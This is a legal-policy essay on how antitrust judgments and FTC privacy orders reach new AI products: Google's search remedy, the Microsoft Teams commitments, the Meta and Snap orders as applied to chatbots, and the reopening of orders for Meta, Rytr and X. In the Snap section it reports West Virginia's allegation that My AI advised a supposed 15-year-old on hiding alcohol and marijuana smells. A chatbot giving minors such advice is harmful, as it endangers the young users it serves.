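Google shows AI answers mainly through AI Overviews, which appear above the usual links, and AI Mode, which works more like a chatbot. Both answer questions on almost any subject, so they seem to meet the court's definition as "features". Meeting the definition may have little practical effect, because both reach users as part of Google Search, which the judgment already covers. The judgment also expressly counts text ads that appear with AI Overviews as search ads.

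With a service like Gmail, it can be unclear what counts as one product. Gmail's drafting tool writes messages and does not look things up. But if Google added a panel that could use the web to answer any question, the panel might be covered even though the rest of Gmail is not. Mehta did not discuss such a case.

In September, the judge remarked that the plaintiffs surely did not want Google's compliance officer to supervise YouTube, Nest or Waymo. He was discussing the officer's role, not the AI definition, but Google later cited the remark as a reason to keep those companies' products out of the definition. The remark supports that reading but does not settle it. Excluding Waymo is easier to support, because driving a car is plainly not answering questions.

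A coding agent is a closer case. It may run on the same model as a general chatbot and be able to explain the French Revolution, but people use it mainly to write software. At the October hearing, the plaintiffs suggested covering AI products that "can" meet a broad array of informational needs. Mehta saw no material difference between that and his own wording. The difference could matter for a coding agent, because it can answer general questions without that being a principal function. This distinction will matter more often as companies build more specialized products on general models.

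The shopping agent shows a possible weakness in the definition. An agent that compares products across the web and then buys one uses a lot of public information, but shopping may not count as "a wide variety of topics", and the agent's main function may be buying things. Yet Google earns its search revenue largely from searches by people looking to buy something. Mehta found that people did not yet commonly use AI products for such searches. An agent that replaced those searches could threaten Google's search business more than many chatbots do, but its maker might still have trouble qualifying for Google's data as an AI company. If Google made the agent, the restrictions on distributing AI products might not apply to it.

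The word "among" helps the definition cover later products. Mehta noted that AI companies want to turn chatbots into "super assistants" that can do any task for a user. Such an assistant would still be covered if it also booked flights and wrote code, as long as answering general questions remained one of its principal functions.

### Parts of the judgment that are tied to 2025

The AI definition is more flexible than some of the duties that depend on it. Google must supply qualified rivals with its ranked web results. But for several extra features, such as maps, images and query corrections, the duty covers what Google offered under its supply contracts on the day of the judgment. If Google invents a better feature in 2028, the text does not clearly require Google to supply it to rivals.

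The duty to share data about users' searches is similarly specific, covering data used to build or run two of Google's internal systems, GLUE and RankEmbed. The US District Court for the District of Columbia wrote "model(s)" for both systems, which probably includes new versions. But if Google replaced either system with something quite different, the two sides could disagree about whether the duty covered data used to build or run the replacement. An AI company might then qualify for help under a broad definition but find that the help was outdated.

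This is because Mehta wanted to limit the data-sharing to what Google had gained from its illegal contracts and did not want to make it hand over its later engineering work. By contrast, the data about Google's index of web pages covers the index used for "any future Google general search products".

### What stopped the judgment from going further

In the Internet Explorer dispute, an unclear clause in a consent decree favored Microsoft. But the Supreme Court has held that once the government has proved an antitrust violation at trial, judges should resolve doubts about the remedy in the government's favor. Mehta applied this rule only to doubts that remained after he had looked at the evidence. He wrote that there could be "no remedy absent a factual basis to support it".

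He applied this to a proposed ban on "self-preferencing", meaning Google's use of Android and Chrome to favor its own search and AI products. The plaintiffs objected, for instance, to a shortcut that let people send a question to Gemini from Chrome's address bar. Mehta refused the ban because the liability trial had not established that such conduct was illegal. He also noted that competitors did the same, with Meta offering its AI through WhatsApp and Instagram, and xAI offering its Grok chatbot through the social network X. The plaintiffs had also failed to prove that a Google component in Android blocked other companies' AI models from using a phone's specialized chips.

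The judgment leaves a considerable gap because it restricts what Google can demand from phone makers, carriers and browser companies but mostly lets Google build Gemini into its own products. Google can use product design to achieve some of what it no longer can by contract, as Microsoft could with Internet Explorer in 1998. Mehta still had strong reasons to refuse a ban, since it would have stopped Google from competing in a way open to everyone else.

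The plaintiffs wanted to close gaps with a general ban on circumvention. It would have covered conduct meant to "replicate the effect" of the illegal contracts, conduct "substantially similar" to what the judgment prohibited, and anything that frustrated the judgment's purposes. Mehta held that all three parts were too vague for an injunction. Many kinds of conduct could have the same effect as an exclusive contract without resembling one. The appeals court had also rejected "substantially similar" in earlier cases where the order gave no examples.

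The plaintiffs tried again in the autumn, proposing a ban on "any exclusive contract" for distributing Google's search and AI products. Their lawyer explained that it would cover accidental gaps between the September opinion and the final text. Mehta also refused this ban, because a company must be able to tell from the order itself what it may not do. The lawyer had conceded that if Mehta tightened the rules for Apple and browser companies, which he did, the plaintiffs might be unable to name a contract that only the general ban would cover. That was good evidence that the ban would have added little in 2025, but such a clause is meant to cover arrangements that nobody can name yet.

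Mehta also guarded against evasion in how he worded the prohibition. Google wanted the judgment to prohibit "agreements" that made one product a condition of getting another. Mehta instead wrote that Google "shall not condition" one product on the other, which covers the conduct whatever form it takes. Google therefore also cannot refuse to license the Play store to a phone maker because it declines to install Search.

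The judgment also kept the language about purposes, as part of a reporting duty. A technical committee must notify the plaintiffs if it believes Google is trying to circumvent the judgment's "intended purposes". The plaintiffs can then ask the court to enforce or modify the judgment. This is slower than a general ban, but Google would know about any new rule before it could be punished for breaking it.

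### Why six years

The plaintiffs asked for the judgment to last ten years, and Google asked for three. Mehta thought three years would be too short for a rival to build a competitive search engine, especially since setting up the data-sharing would take about a year. He thought a ten-year judgment risked "growing stale in these fast-moving times". He chose five years plus one for preparation, partly because the Microsoft judgments of 2002 had lasted five years. The six-year term started 60 days after he entered the judgment, so it runs until early February 2032 unless the court extends it or ends it early.

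A definition is easier to write for a shorter term because it has to fit fewer future products. A shorter term also limits the damage if the wording turns out to be wrong. But a product launched in 2031 might be protected against Google's contracts for only a few months. For four years after the term ends, the plaintiffs can sue over violations that happened during it and ask the court to make Google comply for at least four more years.

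### The appeals

Google has appealed both the finding that it broke the law and the remedies. The federal government and the states have cross-appealed to seek a stronger remedy. The appeals court had not yet scheduled oral argument when the US Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on October 21. If Google overturns the finding against it, the whole judgment will be set aside, including the AI provisions.

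Google argues that the 2002 Microsoft ruling does not support Mehta on AI. It says that protecting middleware helped competition in the monopolized market because middleware could help competing operating systems, but that chatbots do not help other search engines in that way. The government replies that chatbots can help by sending users' questions to a search engine, and that if they can instead replace search engines, the case for covering chatbots is even stronger. The second answer seems right, because a remedy for a monopoly should be able to protect a product that might replace the monopolist's product, as well as one that helps its existing competitors.

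The government also points out that Google itself proposed contract restrictions covering AI. This fairly answers the claim that AI has no place in the judgment, but it gives less support to the data-sharing requirement, which imposes a much heavier duty on Google.

The cross-appeal concerns the ruling that Google may still pay to have its search engine or Gemini installed or set as a default, as long as it follows the rules on conditions and contract length. The plaintiffs had wanted to ban nearly all of its search-related payments. Mehta agreed that a ban might help competition, but feared that it would hurt phone makers and small browser companies that depend on the money. He also thought Google might keep its default positions without paying for them. The US Department of Justice argues that he had to decide first whether the remedy would work without a ban, and could consider harm to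 other companies only when choosing between remedies that would work. It says AI offers a chance for competition, but warns that this "competitive window may close" if Google can keep spending its monopoly profits on distribution.

Gemini's rise since the hearing could strengthen this argument. OpenAI estimated that in December 2024, ChatGPT had about 85% of the US chatbot market and Gemini had 7%. If Gemini has since gained users because Google could pay for placements with its search profits, the judgment has failed to prevent something it was meant to prevent. Based on its position in the district court, Google would probably answer that the AI market is highly competitive, that it has no market power there, and that further restrictions would handicap one competitor. Gemini could also have grown because it improved, or because Google built it into products that the judgment does not restrict.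 Evidence about how new users came to Gemini, and what Google paid for any placements that brought them there, would be more useful than market share in distinguishing between these explanations.

### A European comparison: Microsoft Teams

In September 2025 the European Commission accepted binding commitments from Microsoft about Teams, its program for workplace chat and video meetings. The Commission had been concerned that Microsoft was using its Office programs to give Teams an unfair advantage. Microsoft agreed to sell versions of its Office suites without Teams at a lower price, to let competing programs work with certain Microsoft products, and to let customers move their data out of Teams. Most of the commitments last seven years, but those on compatibility and data last ten.

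AI features that Microsoft adds to Word or Excel appear to fall outside the central commitment. That commitment concerns the sale of Office without Teams, so Microsoft does not have to offer Office without its Copilot assistant. The cheaper suites would lack any AI feature inside Teams, such as a meeting summarizer, because they do not include Teams. The compatibility commitments could help a competing meeting program that has its own AI, but they do not give a general right to replace Copilot.

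The question would be harder if Microsoft moved chat and meetings into Copilot and included Copilot in every suite. The Commission would have to decide whether to treat Copilot as Teams under another name or open a new case. Mehta's definition would be easier to apply to a similar change, because it depends mainly on what the product does.

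## Duties triggered by every new product: the privacy orders against Meta and Snap

Judge Mehta's judgment set special rules for future AI products, so he had to define them by what they do. The FTC's 2020 privacy order against Facebook, now Meta, has no such definition, but its main duties apply to anything the company launches or changes, whether or not the drafters had chatbots in mind. Snap accepted a looser version of these duties in 2014. Both companies have since built AI chatbots into their apps.

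### What the Facebook order requires

The order replaced one from 2012. In July 2019 the government sued Facebook, alleging that it had misled users about how much control they had over their data and what outside companies could see, and that it had failed to run an adequate privacy program. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept new terms. Judge Timothy Kelly approved the deal on April 23, 2020. Four days later the FTC issued the new terms as its own order, over the dissents of Commissioners Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter.

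The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) lasts until at least April 2040. If the government sues over a violation before then, the 20-year term generally restarts on the date of the lawsuit.

Part I bars Facebook, "in connection with any product or service", from misrepresenting "expressly or by implication" how well it protects people's information. That information includes almost anything from or about an individual consumer, so it would include what someone types to a chatbot.

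Part VII of the order requires Facebook to review new products. Before "implementing each new or modified product, service, or practice", the company must assess the risks to people's information, the safeguards against those risks, and whether users get enough notice "and, if necessary, consent". It must then record what it launched, which safeguards it adopted, and whether its reviewers approved the project, approved it with conditions, or rejected it.

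A project that presents a material risk also needs a longer document, a Privacy Review Statement. Completely new products count as a material risk, as do products for minors and material changes in how Facebook uses information. The statement must cover any safeguards that Facebook knew about but did not adopt, "and each reason that those alternates were not implemented." That record makes it hard for the company to claim later that nobody had thought of a safer design.

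Every quarter, Facebook's compliance officers must send a report, with these statements attached, to an outside privacy assessor and to the chief executive, whom the order identifies as Mark Zuckerberg. He must then certify to the FTC that the privacy program complies in all material respects, though he may rely on summaries and on certifications from his staff. The FTC receives the quarterly report only "upon request". It can also demand sworn answers and documents within 14 days, and its staff may pose as customers.

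The FTC (2019) announced that these terms would overhaul how Facebook made privacy decisions. Protti (2020), one of Facebook's chief privacy officers, wrote in *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* that the company had agreed to "fundamentally shift" its approach. But Facebook had said in May 2018 that its privacy team already carried out such reviews, as NDTV reported when the settlement came out. If so, the order mainly added paperwork, supervision and penalties to reviews the company already did. That was still a real change because Facebook could no longer skip a review when it was in a hurry, though its own staff continued to decide the conclusions.

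Some parts of the order are much more specific. Part IV forbids Facebook to target advertising with phone numbers that users had provided for account security before the order. The government had accused Facebook of misleading users about this use of their numbers. Part VI restricts facial recognition, but only for people who have a setting called "Tag Suggestions". These rules protect users more firmly than a review does, but they cover only practices that the drafters already knew about.

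### Advertising based on chatbot conversations

Meta launched its AI assistants in September 2023. On October 1, 2025, it announced that from December 16 it would use people's text and voice conversations with its chatbots to choose which advertisements and other content to show them. It offered no way to opt out other than not using the chatbots.

Thirty-six organizations, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected to the plan in a letter to the FTC on October 30. EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025) argued that the plan was "plainly" a new or modified practice under the 2020 order. The signatories added that chatbot conversations are more sensitive than ordinary browsing data because people confide in chatbots about their relationships, mental health and politics.

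The order almost certainly applied to Meta's use of chatbot conversations to target ads. The chatbots and the advertising system already existed, but this was a new use of information, and the order gives a material change in use as an example of a material risk. The wording leaves very little to argue about, unlike in the Internet Explorer case, where the parties argued for eight months over whether a browser was part of Windows. Meta has not publicly disputed that the order covered the change.

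Meta therefore had to complete a review before December 16 and very likely had to write a Privacy Review Statement. Asking users for permission first is an obvious safeguard that Meta must have known about. If Meta followed the order, its files should contain a document explaining why it did not ask.

But once Meta had done the review, the order did not forbid it from using conversations to choose advertisements. The order bans advertising use outright only for security phone numbers. It requires consent to a new use only "if necessary", and Meta is the first to decide whether it is. Express consent is mandatory in a few situations, mainly when Meta shares restricted information with outside companies beyond what a user's privacy settings allow. That rule probably does not apply here, because Meta can choose advertisements for a user without giving the advertiser the conversation.

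The FTC could argue that the order goes further, because Part VII requires safeguards that "control for" material risks and take account of how sensitive the information is. On that reading, a review that approved the use of intimate conversations without any opt-out would breach the order even if Meta had completed every document. Meta could answer that the relevant risks are unauthorized uses of information, and that a use it has announced to users is not unauthorized. Meta would also benefit from the usual rule that unclear wording favors the company. The appeals court that threw out the LabMD order in 2018 objected to a similarly general duty, although LabMD had fought its order and Facebook agreed to this one.

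The organizations asked the FTC to make Meta suspend the plan until the agency had investigated and approved it. The order does not give the FTC the power to approve products before launch. To stop the plan, the agency would have to persuade a court that Meta had violated the order, or use its general powers against unfair and deceptive practices. The organizations urged it to use those powers too, arguing that people reasonably expect their chats to stay out of advertising and cannot easily avoid the harm.

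### Whether Meta misled its users

The letter also relied on the ban on misrepresentation. Meta published a post about privacy when it launched the assistants in 2023, and said in later notices that it used conversations to train its AI models. According to EPIC, Meta did not mention advertising in any of them until October 2025. Meta then e-mailed users that it would "start using your interactions with AIs to personalize your experiences and ads". The organizations considered this too brief and objected that most people do not read corporate blogs.

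This argument seems weaker than the one about reviews. If Meta did not use conversations for advertising before December 2025, its earlier notices were accurate when it wrote them. A company can change a practice if it tells people, and the e-mail was short but fairly clear. The organizations would have a better case if Meta had promised to keep chats out of advertising, or if it had used conversations from before the change, but the letter gives no example of either.

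In its October announcement, Meta defended the change by comparing a chat about hiking to liking a page about hiking, which it already used to select ads. It also said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to target ads. Smalley reported in *Coalition calls on FTC to block Meta from using chatbot interactions* that a Meta spokesperson declined to comment on the letter.

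The assurance about sensitive topics answers part of the organizations' complaint. It is also a statement about how Meta uses people's information, so if it is false, Meta has violated Part I of the order. Bans on misrepresentation apply to new products in this way because companies nearly always have to describe a new product to sell it or to reassure its users. The drafters do not need to predict the product, since it can be judged against the company's own description. The FTC applied its 2011 order against Google in this way when the company misdescribed its cookies in Safari.

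Such bans can stay in force for a long time. In June 2026 the FTC asked a court to hold Shawn Talbott, a dietary supplement seller, in contempt of a 2005 order. The motion concerns deceptive health claims, according to the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026). Nine days before filing it, the agency sued Talbott and the supplement company Amare over how they marketed Amare's products.

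A ban on misrepresentation does not stop a company from doing something invasive if it discloses it. The ban may even encourage vague privacy policies, since a company has less to misrepresent if it promises little. The Meta and Snap orders also cover only claims about privacy and security, so if either company falsely advertised a chatbot as suitable for children, the FTC would normally have to rely on the general law.

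### What the FTC did about Meta

The FTC has not publicly answered the letter. Its list of court cases at the end of June 2026 includes no new lawsuit accusing Meta of violating the 2020 order. The only Facebook case among its civil penalty actions is the 2019 lawsuit, which continues because Meta is contesting a separate attempt to tighten the order.

The FTC may still have considered the advertising plan. It could have requested Meta's quarterly report, read the review and found nothing wrong. The public cannot tell, because the order does not require Meta or the FTC to publish the reviews. When the FTC accused Meta of failings in its privacy program in 2023, it released only a redacted version of its *Commission Order to Show Cause*.

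The organizations' most modest request was that the FTC say whether it had looked at Meta's review. The public would then have known whether anyone outside the company's compliance system had checked it. Without an answer, outsiders can argue only from the order and Meta's announcements, as the organizations did.

### Snap's order and My AI

The FTC's December 2014 *Decision and Order* against Snapchat also covers products created after the parties agreed to it. Its ban on misrepresentation extends to "any communications or content" that passes through Snap's products, and the privacy program it requires must address risks from "new and existing products and services for consumers". Both parts plainly cover Snap's chatbot, My AI.

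The Snap order is less demanding than the later one against Facebook:

| | Snap, 2014 | Facebook, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must review | Privacy risks across its new and existing products | Each new or modified product, service or practice |
| When | No fixed moment, as long as the program works | Before launch |
| What it must write down | The privacy program as a whole | Every review, with a longer statement for material risks |
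| Main documents the FTC gets without asking | An early compliance report and the first outside assessment | Every outside assessment, certifications by the chief executive and reports of certain data incidents |
| Earliest end date | December 2034 | April 2040 |

Snap's order requires the company to give the FTC outside assessments after the first only if the agency requests them, and Snap then has ten days to comply. The FTC would therefore not have received an assessment covering My AI's launch unless it asked for one.

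Both orders also have a more basic limit, which is that they deal with what happens to people's information, while much of the criticism of My AI concerned what it told teenagers. Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot* (2026) describes a lawsuit that the state's attorney general filed on November 5, 2026. The complaint cites tests in which My AI advised a supposed 15-year-old on hiding the smell of alcohol and marijuana. A company could do a flawless privacy review of such a chatbot without discovering this problem, because it involves no misuse of data.

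Two of West Virginia's other allegations would fit the 2014 order much better. The state says that My AI could see a child's location even when the child had turned on Ghost Mode, a setting that hides it from friends. It also says that Snap wrongly told users in its privacy policy that it did not share private communications with service providers. If Snap misdescribed either practice, it probably violated the FTC order as well as state law. Snap could reply that it only promised that Ghost Mode would hide a user's location from friends. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

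### The referral to the Justice Department

The FTC said on January 16, 2025 that its review of Snap's compliance with the 2014 order had grown to cover "additional potential violations" of the FTC Act. It referred a complaint to the Justice Department, but the complaint is still not public, so nobody outside the case knows how much it relies on the order.

The evidence is unclear on whether the order played a part. The investigation's origin suggests that it did. So does the referral, since the FTC must refer violations of its orders. But as Bloomberg Law explained, the agency must also refer other cases in which it seeks civil penalties, such as those under the children's privacy law. In its statement, the FTC mentioned "risks and harms to young users" and did not accuse Snap of breaking the order.

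All three Democratic commissioners voted for the referral at a closed meeting four days before President Trump took office. The FTC recorded the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, as absent from the vote to announce it. Holyoak (2025) criticized the agency's chair, Lina Khan, for disclosing a referral that the FTC would usually keep confidential.

Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc*, wrote that the complaint misread Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and was "in direct conflict with the guarantees of the First Amendment." He said he could not give his full reasons while the complaint was secret, but promised to if the Justice Department filed it. Snap also raised the First Amendment, and told the Los Angeles Times that the complaint ignored its safety measures, contained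 inaccuracies and failed to identify any tangible harm.

Ferguson may have meant that the government cannot punish a company for what its chatbot says. That would be a serious objection to a complaint about harmful advice. It would be much less convincing against a charge that Snap had lied about its use of data or failed to assess a privacy risk, since neither charge depends on the chatbot's opinions. His objection is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that the complaint went well beyond the 2014 order. Even his reference to Section 5 could fit either kind of claim, because that section also contains the penalties for violating FTC orders.

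The Justice Department never filed the complaint. Slaughter, who was fighting Trump's attempt to remove her from the FTC, told CNBC in September 2025, "We don't know what has happened to that complaint." Newsio's *FTC commissioner questions status of Snap AI chatbot complaint* (2025) reported that the department did not immediately respond to questions about it.

Snap's *2025 Annual Report* explained, in a section about business risks, that the department had not acted within the time the law allows, so the complaint had gone back to the FTC. The FTC Act gives the department 45 days, so the FTC had probably regained control of the case by early March 2025, six months before Slaughter's interview. Snap added that the FTC had taken no further action and that it had "no indication they will do so".

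This is the company's own account, but public records are consistent with it. The FTC's page titled *United States of America, Plaintiff, v. Snap, Inc., a corporation, Defendant* lists only the two statements from January 2025 and no court filings. In June 2026, the FTC's list of civil penalty cases did not include Snap. If the government had sued over a violation of the 2014 order, the order's 20-year term would have restarted. Without such a suit, the order still ends in December 2034.

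Ferguson became chairman of the FTC soon after opposing the complaint, so the agency's inaction is not surprising. Snap's duties under the 2014 order had not changed, and the agency was still enforcing other orders. In September 2025, for example, the government sued the business data company Dun & Bradstreet for violating a 2022 FTC order, and a court approved a settlement with a civil penalty the following January.

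West Virginia can sue under its own consumer protection law without the FTC's permission. But it cannot collect the federal penalties for violating the 2014 order, and it has to prove its claims about My AI without that order's reporting and inspection powers.

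## Reopening or cancelling an order after the technology changes

Meta's 2020 order required the company to review the privacy risks of its chatbots, but it did not let the FTC block the chatbots. An agency that wants to require more than an existing order does has to change the order, and a company that wants to do less has to get it changed. Since 2023 the FTC has tried to tighten Meta's order and has cancelled another against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. X, formerly Twitter, has asked the agency to cancel a third, arguing in part that this would help American AI.

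### What it takes to change an order

*Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992) made consent decrees easier to change. In 1979 officials in Boston settled a lawsuit over jail conditions by promising a new jail in which each person awaiting trial would have his own cell. The number of detainees then grew faster than forecast, and the sheriff asked to put two men in some of the cells. The trial judge refused because the sheriff had not shown a "grievous wrong", the test from 1932. The Supreme Court sent the case back to be decided under a more flexible test. Under that test, whoever wants the revision must prove a significant change in circumstances, and the revision must be "suitably tailored" to that change.

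The Court described three kinds of factual change that could justify modifying a decree: changes that make it much harder to obey, unforeseen obstacles that make it unworkable, and changes that mean enforcing it would harm the public. But a party ordinarily cannot rely on a change it actually anticipated when it signed. In the Internet Explorer dispute, Microsoft argued that the government had known about Microsoft's browser plans before the 1995 decree. Microsoft made that argument to show what the decree meant, but it would also have made it harder for the government to get the decree modified.

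*Rufo* concerned a public institution, but in 1995 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied its test to the decree that had broken up AT&T. A government can also ask for tougher terms. In 1968 the Supreme Court held that a judge could tighten a litigated judgment against a maker of shoe machinery if the judgment had failed to restore competition after ten years.

The AT&T decree of 1982 split off AT&T's local telephone business into seven regional companies and barred them from "information services", which covered almost any service that stored, processed or supplied information over telephone lines. The ban was meant to stop the companies from using their local monopolies to favor their own services over those of competitors who needed their lines. Under the decree, the court would lift the ban for any company that showed there was "no substantial possibility" of this harming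 competition, and the Justice Department promised to review the restrictions every three years. At the first review, in 1987, the department supported lifting the ban, but Judge Harold Greene kept most of it. He soon allowed voice mail and some other services. In 1990 the D.C. Circuit held that he had been too strict about a change that neither AT&T nor the government opposed, and in 1991 he reluctantly lifted the rest. The ban lasted more than seven years after the breakup, despite the removal clause and scheduled reviews, while the market for such services was growing quickly.

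Section 5(b) of the FTC Act allows the Commission to reopen an order because of changed conditions or the public interest. A company petitions for this under the FTC's rule 2.51. If the Commission itself wants the change, it follows rule 3.72 and serves an order to show cause, which explains the proposed change and gives the company 30 days to answer.

The public-interest ground is much looser than the *Rufo* standard because it doesn't require any change outside the agency. In the Rytr case, the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cited old court rulings that give the commissioners "broad discretion" to decide what the public interest requires. Under those rulings, the commissioners don't have to meet a higher standard to reopen an order than they did to issue it.

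The European Commission can reopen a competition case that it closed by accepting a company's commitments if the facts behind its decision change materially, the company breaches the commitments, or the parties gave incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission then resumes its investigation, but reopening does not itself change the commitments. The company can offer new ones or risk a finding that it broke the law. If Microsoft moved the functions of Teams into Copilot, the Commission could therefore reopen the Teams case instead of interpreting the existing commitments broadly enough to cover Copilot.

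| Commitment | Who can start the process | Grounds for a change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent decree or litigated judgment | Any party | A significant change in fact or law, and a revision that fits it | The judge |
| FTC order, at the company's request | The company under the order | Changed conditions of fact or law, or the public interest | The commissioners |
| FTC order, on the agency's initiative | The FTC | The same two grounds | The commissioners |
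| European competition commitment | The European Commission, on request or by itself | A material change in the facts, a breach, or incomplete, incorrect or misleading information | The European Commission |

### Meta: who may tighten the 2020 order

In May 2023 the FTC proposed to bar Meta from using data about minors to target advertising or feed its algorithms. The proposal would also have barred Meta from launching new products or services until its outside assessor confirmed that its privacy program had no weaknesses, according to MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*. Four months later, Meta launched its AI assistants. If the new terms had been in force, Meta would have needed that confirmation before the launch, and it could not later have used teenagers' conversations with the assistants to choose which ads to show them.

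The FTC based the proposal mainly on alleged misconduct, not on AI. An assessor had found "several gaps and weaknesses" in Meta's privacy program. The agency also cited coding errors in Messenger Kids, the company's messaging app for children, that between 2017 and 2019 let children communicate with people their parents had not approved.

This evidence fits section 5(b) better than *Rufo*. A company's failure to follow an order is not obviously a change in circumstances, especially when the parties foresaw possible violations and set penalties for them. The errors in Messenger Kids also happened before the 2020 order took effect, although the FTC could argue that it learned of them later. Under section 5(b), the FTC could say that the public interest required stronger terms even without the change in facts needed under *Rufo*. So it matters a great deal whether the FTC or a court has the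 power to change the order.

The doubt arose because the 2020 settlement had two parts. Judge Kelly signed a five-page court order that set the penalty and required Facebook to consent to a new FTC order. The parties attached the text of the FTC order, which contained nearly all the privacy duties, as "Attachment A". The court order gave Kelly continuing authority over its own "construction, modification, and enforcement", but neither document stated whether Attachment A was part of the court order.

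Meta at first filed no answer with the FTC and asked Kelly to stop the proceeding. He refused in November 2023, reasoning that he had no authority over Attachment A because it had become binding only when the FTC issued it. That month Meta (2023) filed a separate lawsuit that challenged the FTC's proceeding but did not contest the accusations. In January 2024 the FTC (2024) concluded that section 5(b) allowed it to modify consent orders, subject to Meta's pending appeal. Meta then opposed the proposed terms in a 179-page filing with the agency.

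The D.C. Circuit reversed Kelly in *United States v. Facebook, Inc* (May 2025). Judge Randolph found the wording ambiguous about whether Attachment A was part of the court's order. The attachment had the FTC's heading, docket number and signature, but the court order's title referred to "injunctive relief", and the only such relief was in the attachment. Randolph therefore looked to Kelly's opinion approving the settlement. In it, Kelly had praised the court order for defining its terms in detail and setting deadlines, although those definitions and deadlines were all in Attachment A. He had also warned Facebook that he would impose a harsher penalty if it violated the amended FTC order. Randolph concluded that Attachment A was part of the court's order and that Kelly had authority over both documents.

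The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether the FTC could still modify the order. It returned that question to Kelly, and Meta renewed its request for an injunction. Meta argues that the agency cannot revise a federal court's final judgment and that it bargained for a judge to settle any disputes. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta's lawyer told Kelly at a hearing in November 2026 that his court had exclusive jurisdiction. No ruling had been reported by early December.

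Meta's argument has obvious appeal because a party to a court decree normally cannot rewrite it alone. But the FTC has a good reply, since Meta agreed to the entry of an FTC order long after Congress gave the agency power to modify its orders. A judge could reasonably read Attachment A as part of the decree and still conclude that the parties accepted this power along with it. The appeals court's reasoning would allow either result.

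The proposal has had no legal effect for more than three years, so Meta introduced its assistants and chatbot-based advertising under the 2020 terms. Even if the FTC wins the dispute over its authority, it will still have to decide whether terms it drafted before those products existed are appropriate.

### Rytr: an order cancelled within about a year

The FTC's case against Rytr concerned generative AI from the start. Rytr's service wrote many kinds of text for subscribers, including customer reviews. The 2024 complaint alleged that it could produce detailed, genuine-sounding reviews with little input from the user, and that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of them. Rytr settled, and the FTC's order of December 16, 2024 barred it from offering any service dedicated to, or promoted for, generating reviews or testimonials. Commissioners Ferguson and Holyoak dissented.

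In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December, the FTC, now chaired by Ferguson, cancelled the Rytr order. Rytr consented and gave up its procedural rights, so the Commission did not have to issue an order to show cause.

The FTC relied on the public-interest ground and did not claim that AI had changed since the settlement. It concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law. The complaint had accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive people, but it did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with the tool, or that Rytr knew anyone planned to. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones. The Commission now agreed that the tool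 had legitimate uses, such as drafting an honest review. It reasoned that the order burdened AI without protecting anyone, because there was no violation to correct.

The lack of evidence about published reviews was a real weakness in the complaint. The comparison with pencils is less convincing, because the order banned only services dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose, and Rytr could go on selling its other writing tools. A court might have considered that limit important, but no court heard the case. Rytr had settled, and a year later the two sides agreed that the order should be set aside, so nobody in the proceeding had a reason to defend it.

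The decision is a narrower precedent for other companies than its language about innovation suggests. The Commission first found no violation, and only then found that the burden on AI was undue. It did not hold that a valid order must end because compliance slows an AI company. It also wrote that companies should face enforcement if they use AI to break the law or deceive consumers about what their AI can do. It cited as an example its order against DoNotPay, which had advertised an AI "robot lawyer".

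The FTC had also used this reasoning outside technology. Earlier in 2025 the oil executive Scott Sheffield asked it to cancel an order that barred ExxonMobil from giving him a board seat. The FTC denied his petition because rule 2.51 allows only the company under an order to petition, and this order was against Exxon. But it cancelled the order on its own initiative, with Exxon's consent. It said the original complaint was so deficient that keeping the restrictions would damage the agency's credibility. The AI Action Plan gave the FTC a reason to look at Rytr's order, but the agency was already willing to cancel settlements whose legal basis it rejected.

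### X: a request for release in the name of AI

In 2011 Twitter, now X, accepted a 20-year FTC order after hackers got into its internal systems. From about 2013 to 2019 it targeted advertising using phone numbers and e-mail addresses that people had supplied for account security. In May 2022 it paid $150 million and accepted a new 20-year order. The new order requires a privacy and security program, which an outside assessor must examine every two years, and lets FTC staff demand sworn answers and documents within 14 days.

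Four years later, X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) asked the FTC to cancel that order or let it expire by the end of 2026. X relied on both grounds in section 5(b). It cited AI as a public interest reason, but most of its argument about changed conditions was about the company itself.

X argues that the Twitter which signed the order "no longer exists". Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, merged it into X Corp. and replaced its leaders. The FTC did cancel old orders against National Comics in 1995, after new owners had turned it into DC Comics. But the 2022 order expressly binds Twitter's "successors and assigns", so its drafters had provided for a sale. Musk had also signed the agreement to buy Twitter a month before the FTC issued the order. Under *Rufo*, an event so clearly expected would ordinarily be a poor reason to modify an order. Section 5(b) does not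 include that rule, but the same objection has force there. Budington (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *EFF and Allies* that a change of name should not end a company's privacy duties.

X's better argument is that the order has achieved its purpose. Its assessor, FTI Consulting, found that X had implemented the required program, and X reports no material violations. X also says that European and other laws already require much of the same work, so the program would continue without the order. If so, cancelling the order would save X less, mainly the cost of outside assessments and dealings with the FTC. It is also hard to tell whether X has complied because its culture changed or because an assessor was checking.

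X puts its costs since 2022 at nearly $17 million and says it has answered more than 200 FTC demands and produced more than 22,000 documents. It gives the same demand and document figures for the period up to mid-2023 as for the whole period since Musk's purchase. This suggests that most of the demands came early, so they are weak evidence of the burden X faces now. In a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden calculated the cost at about $4.25 million a year, for a company that Musk bought for $44 billion.

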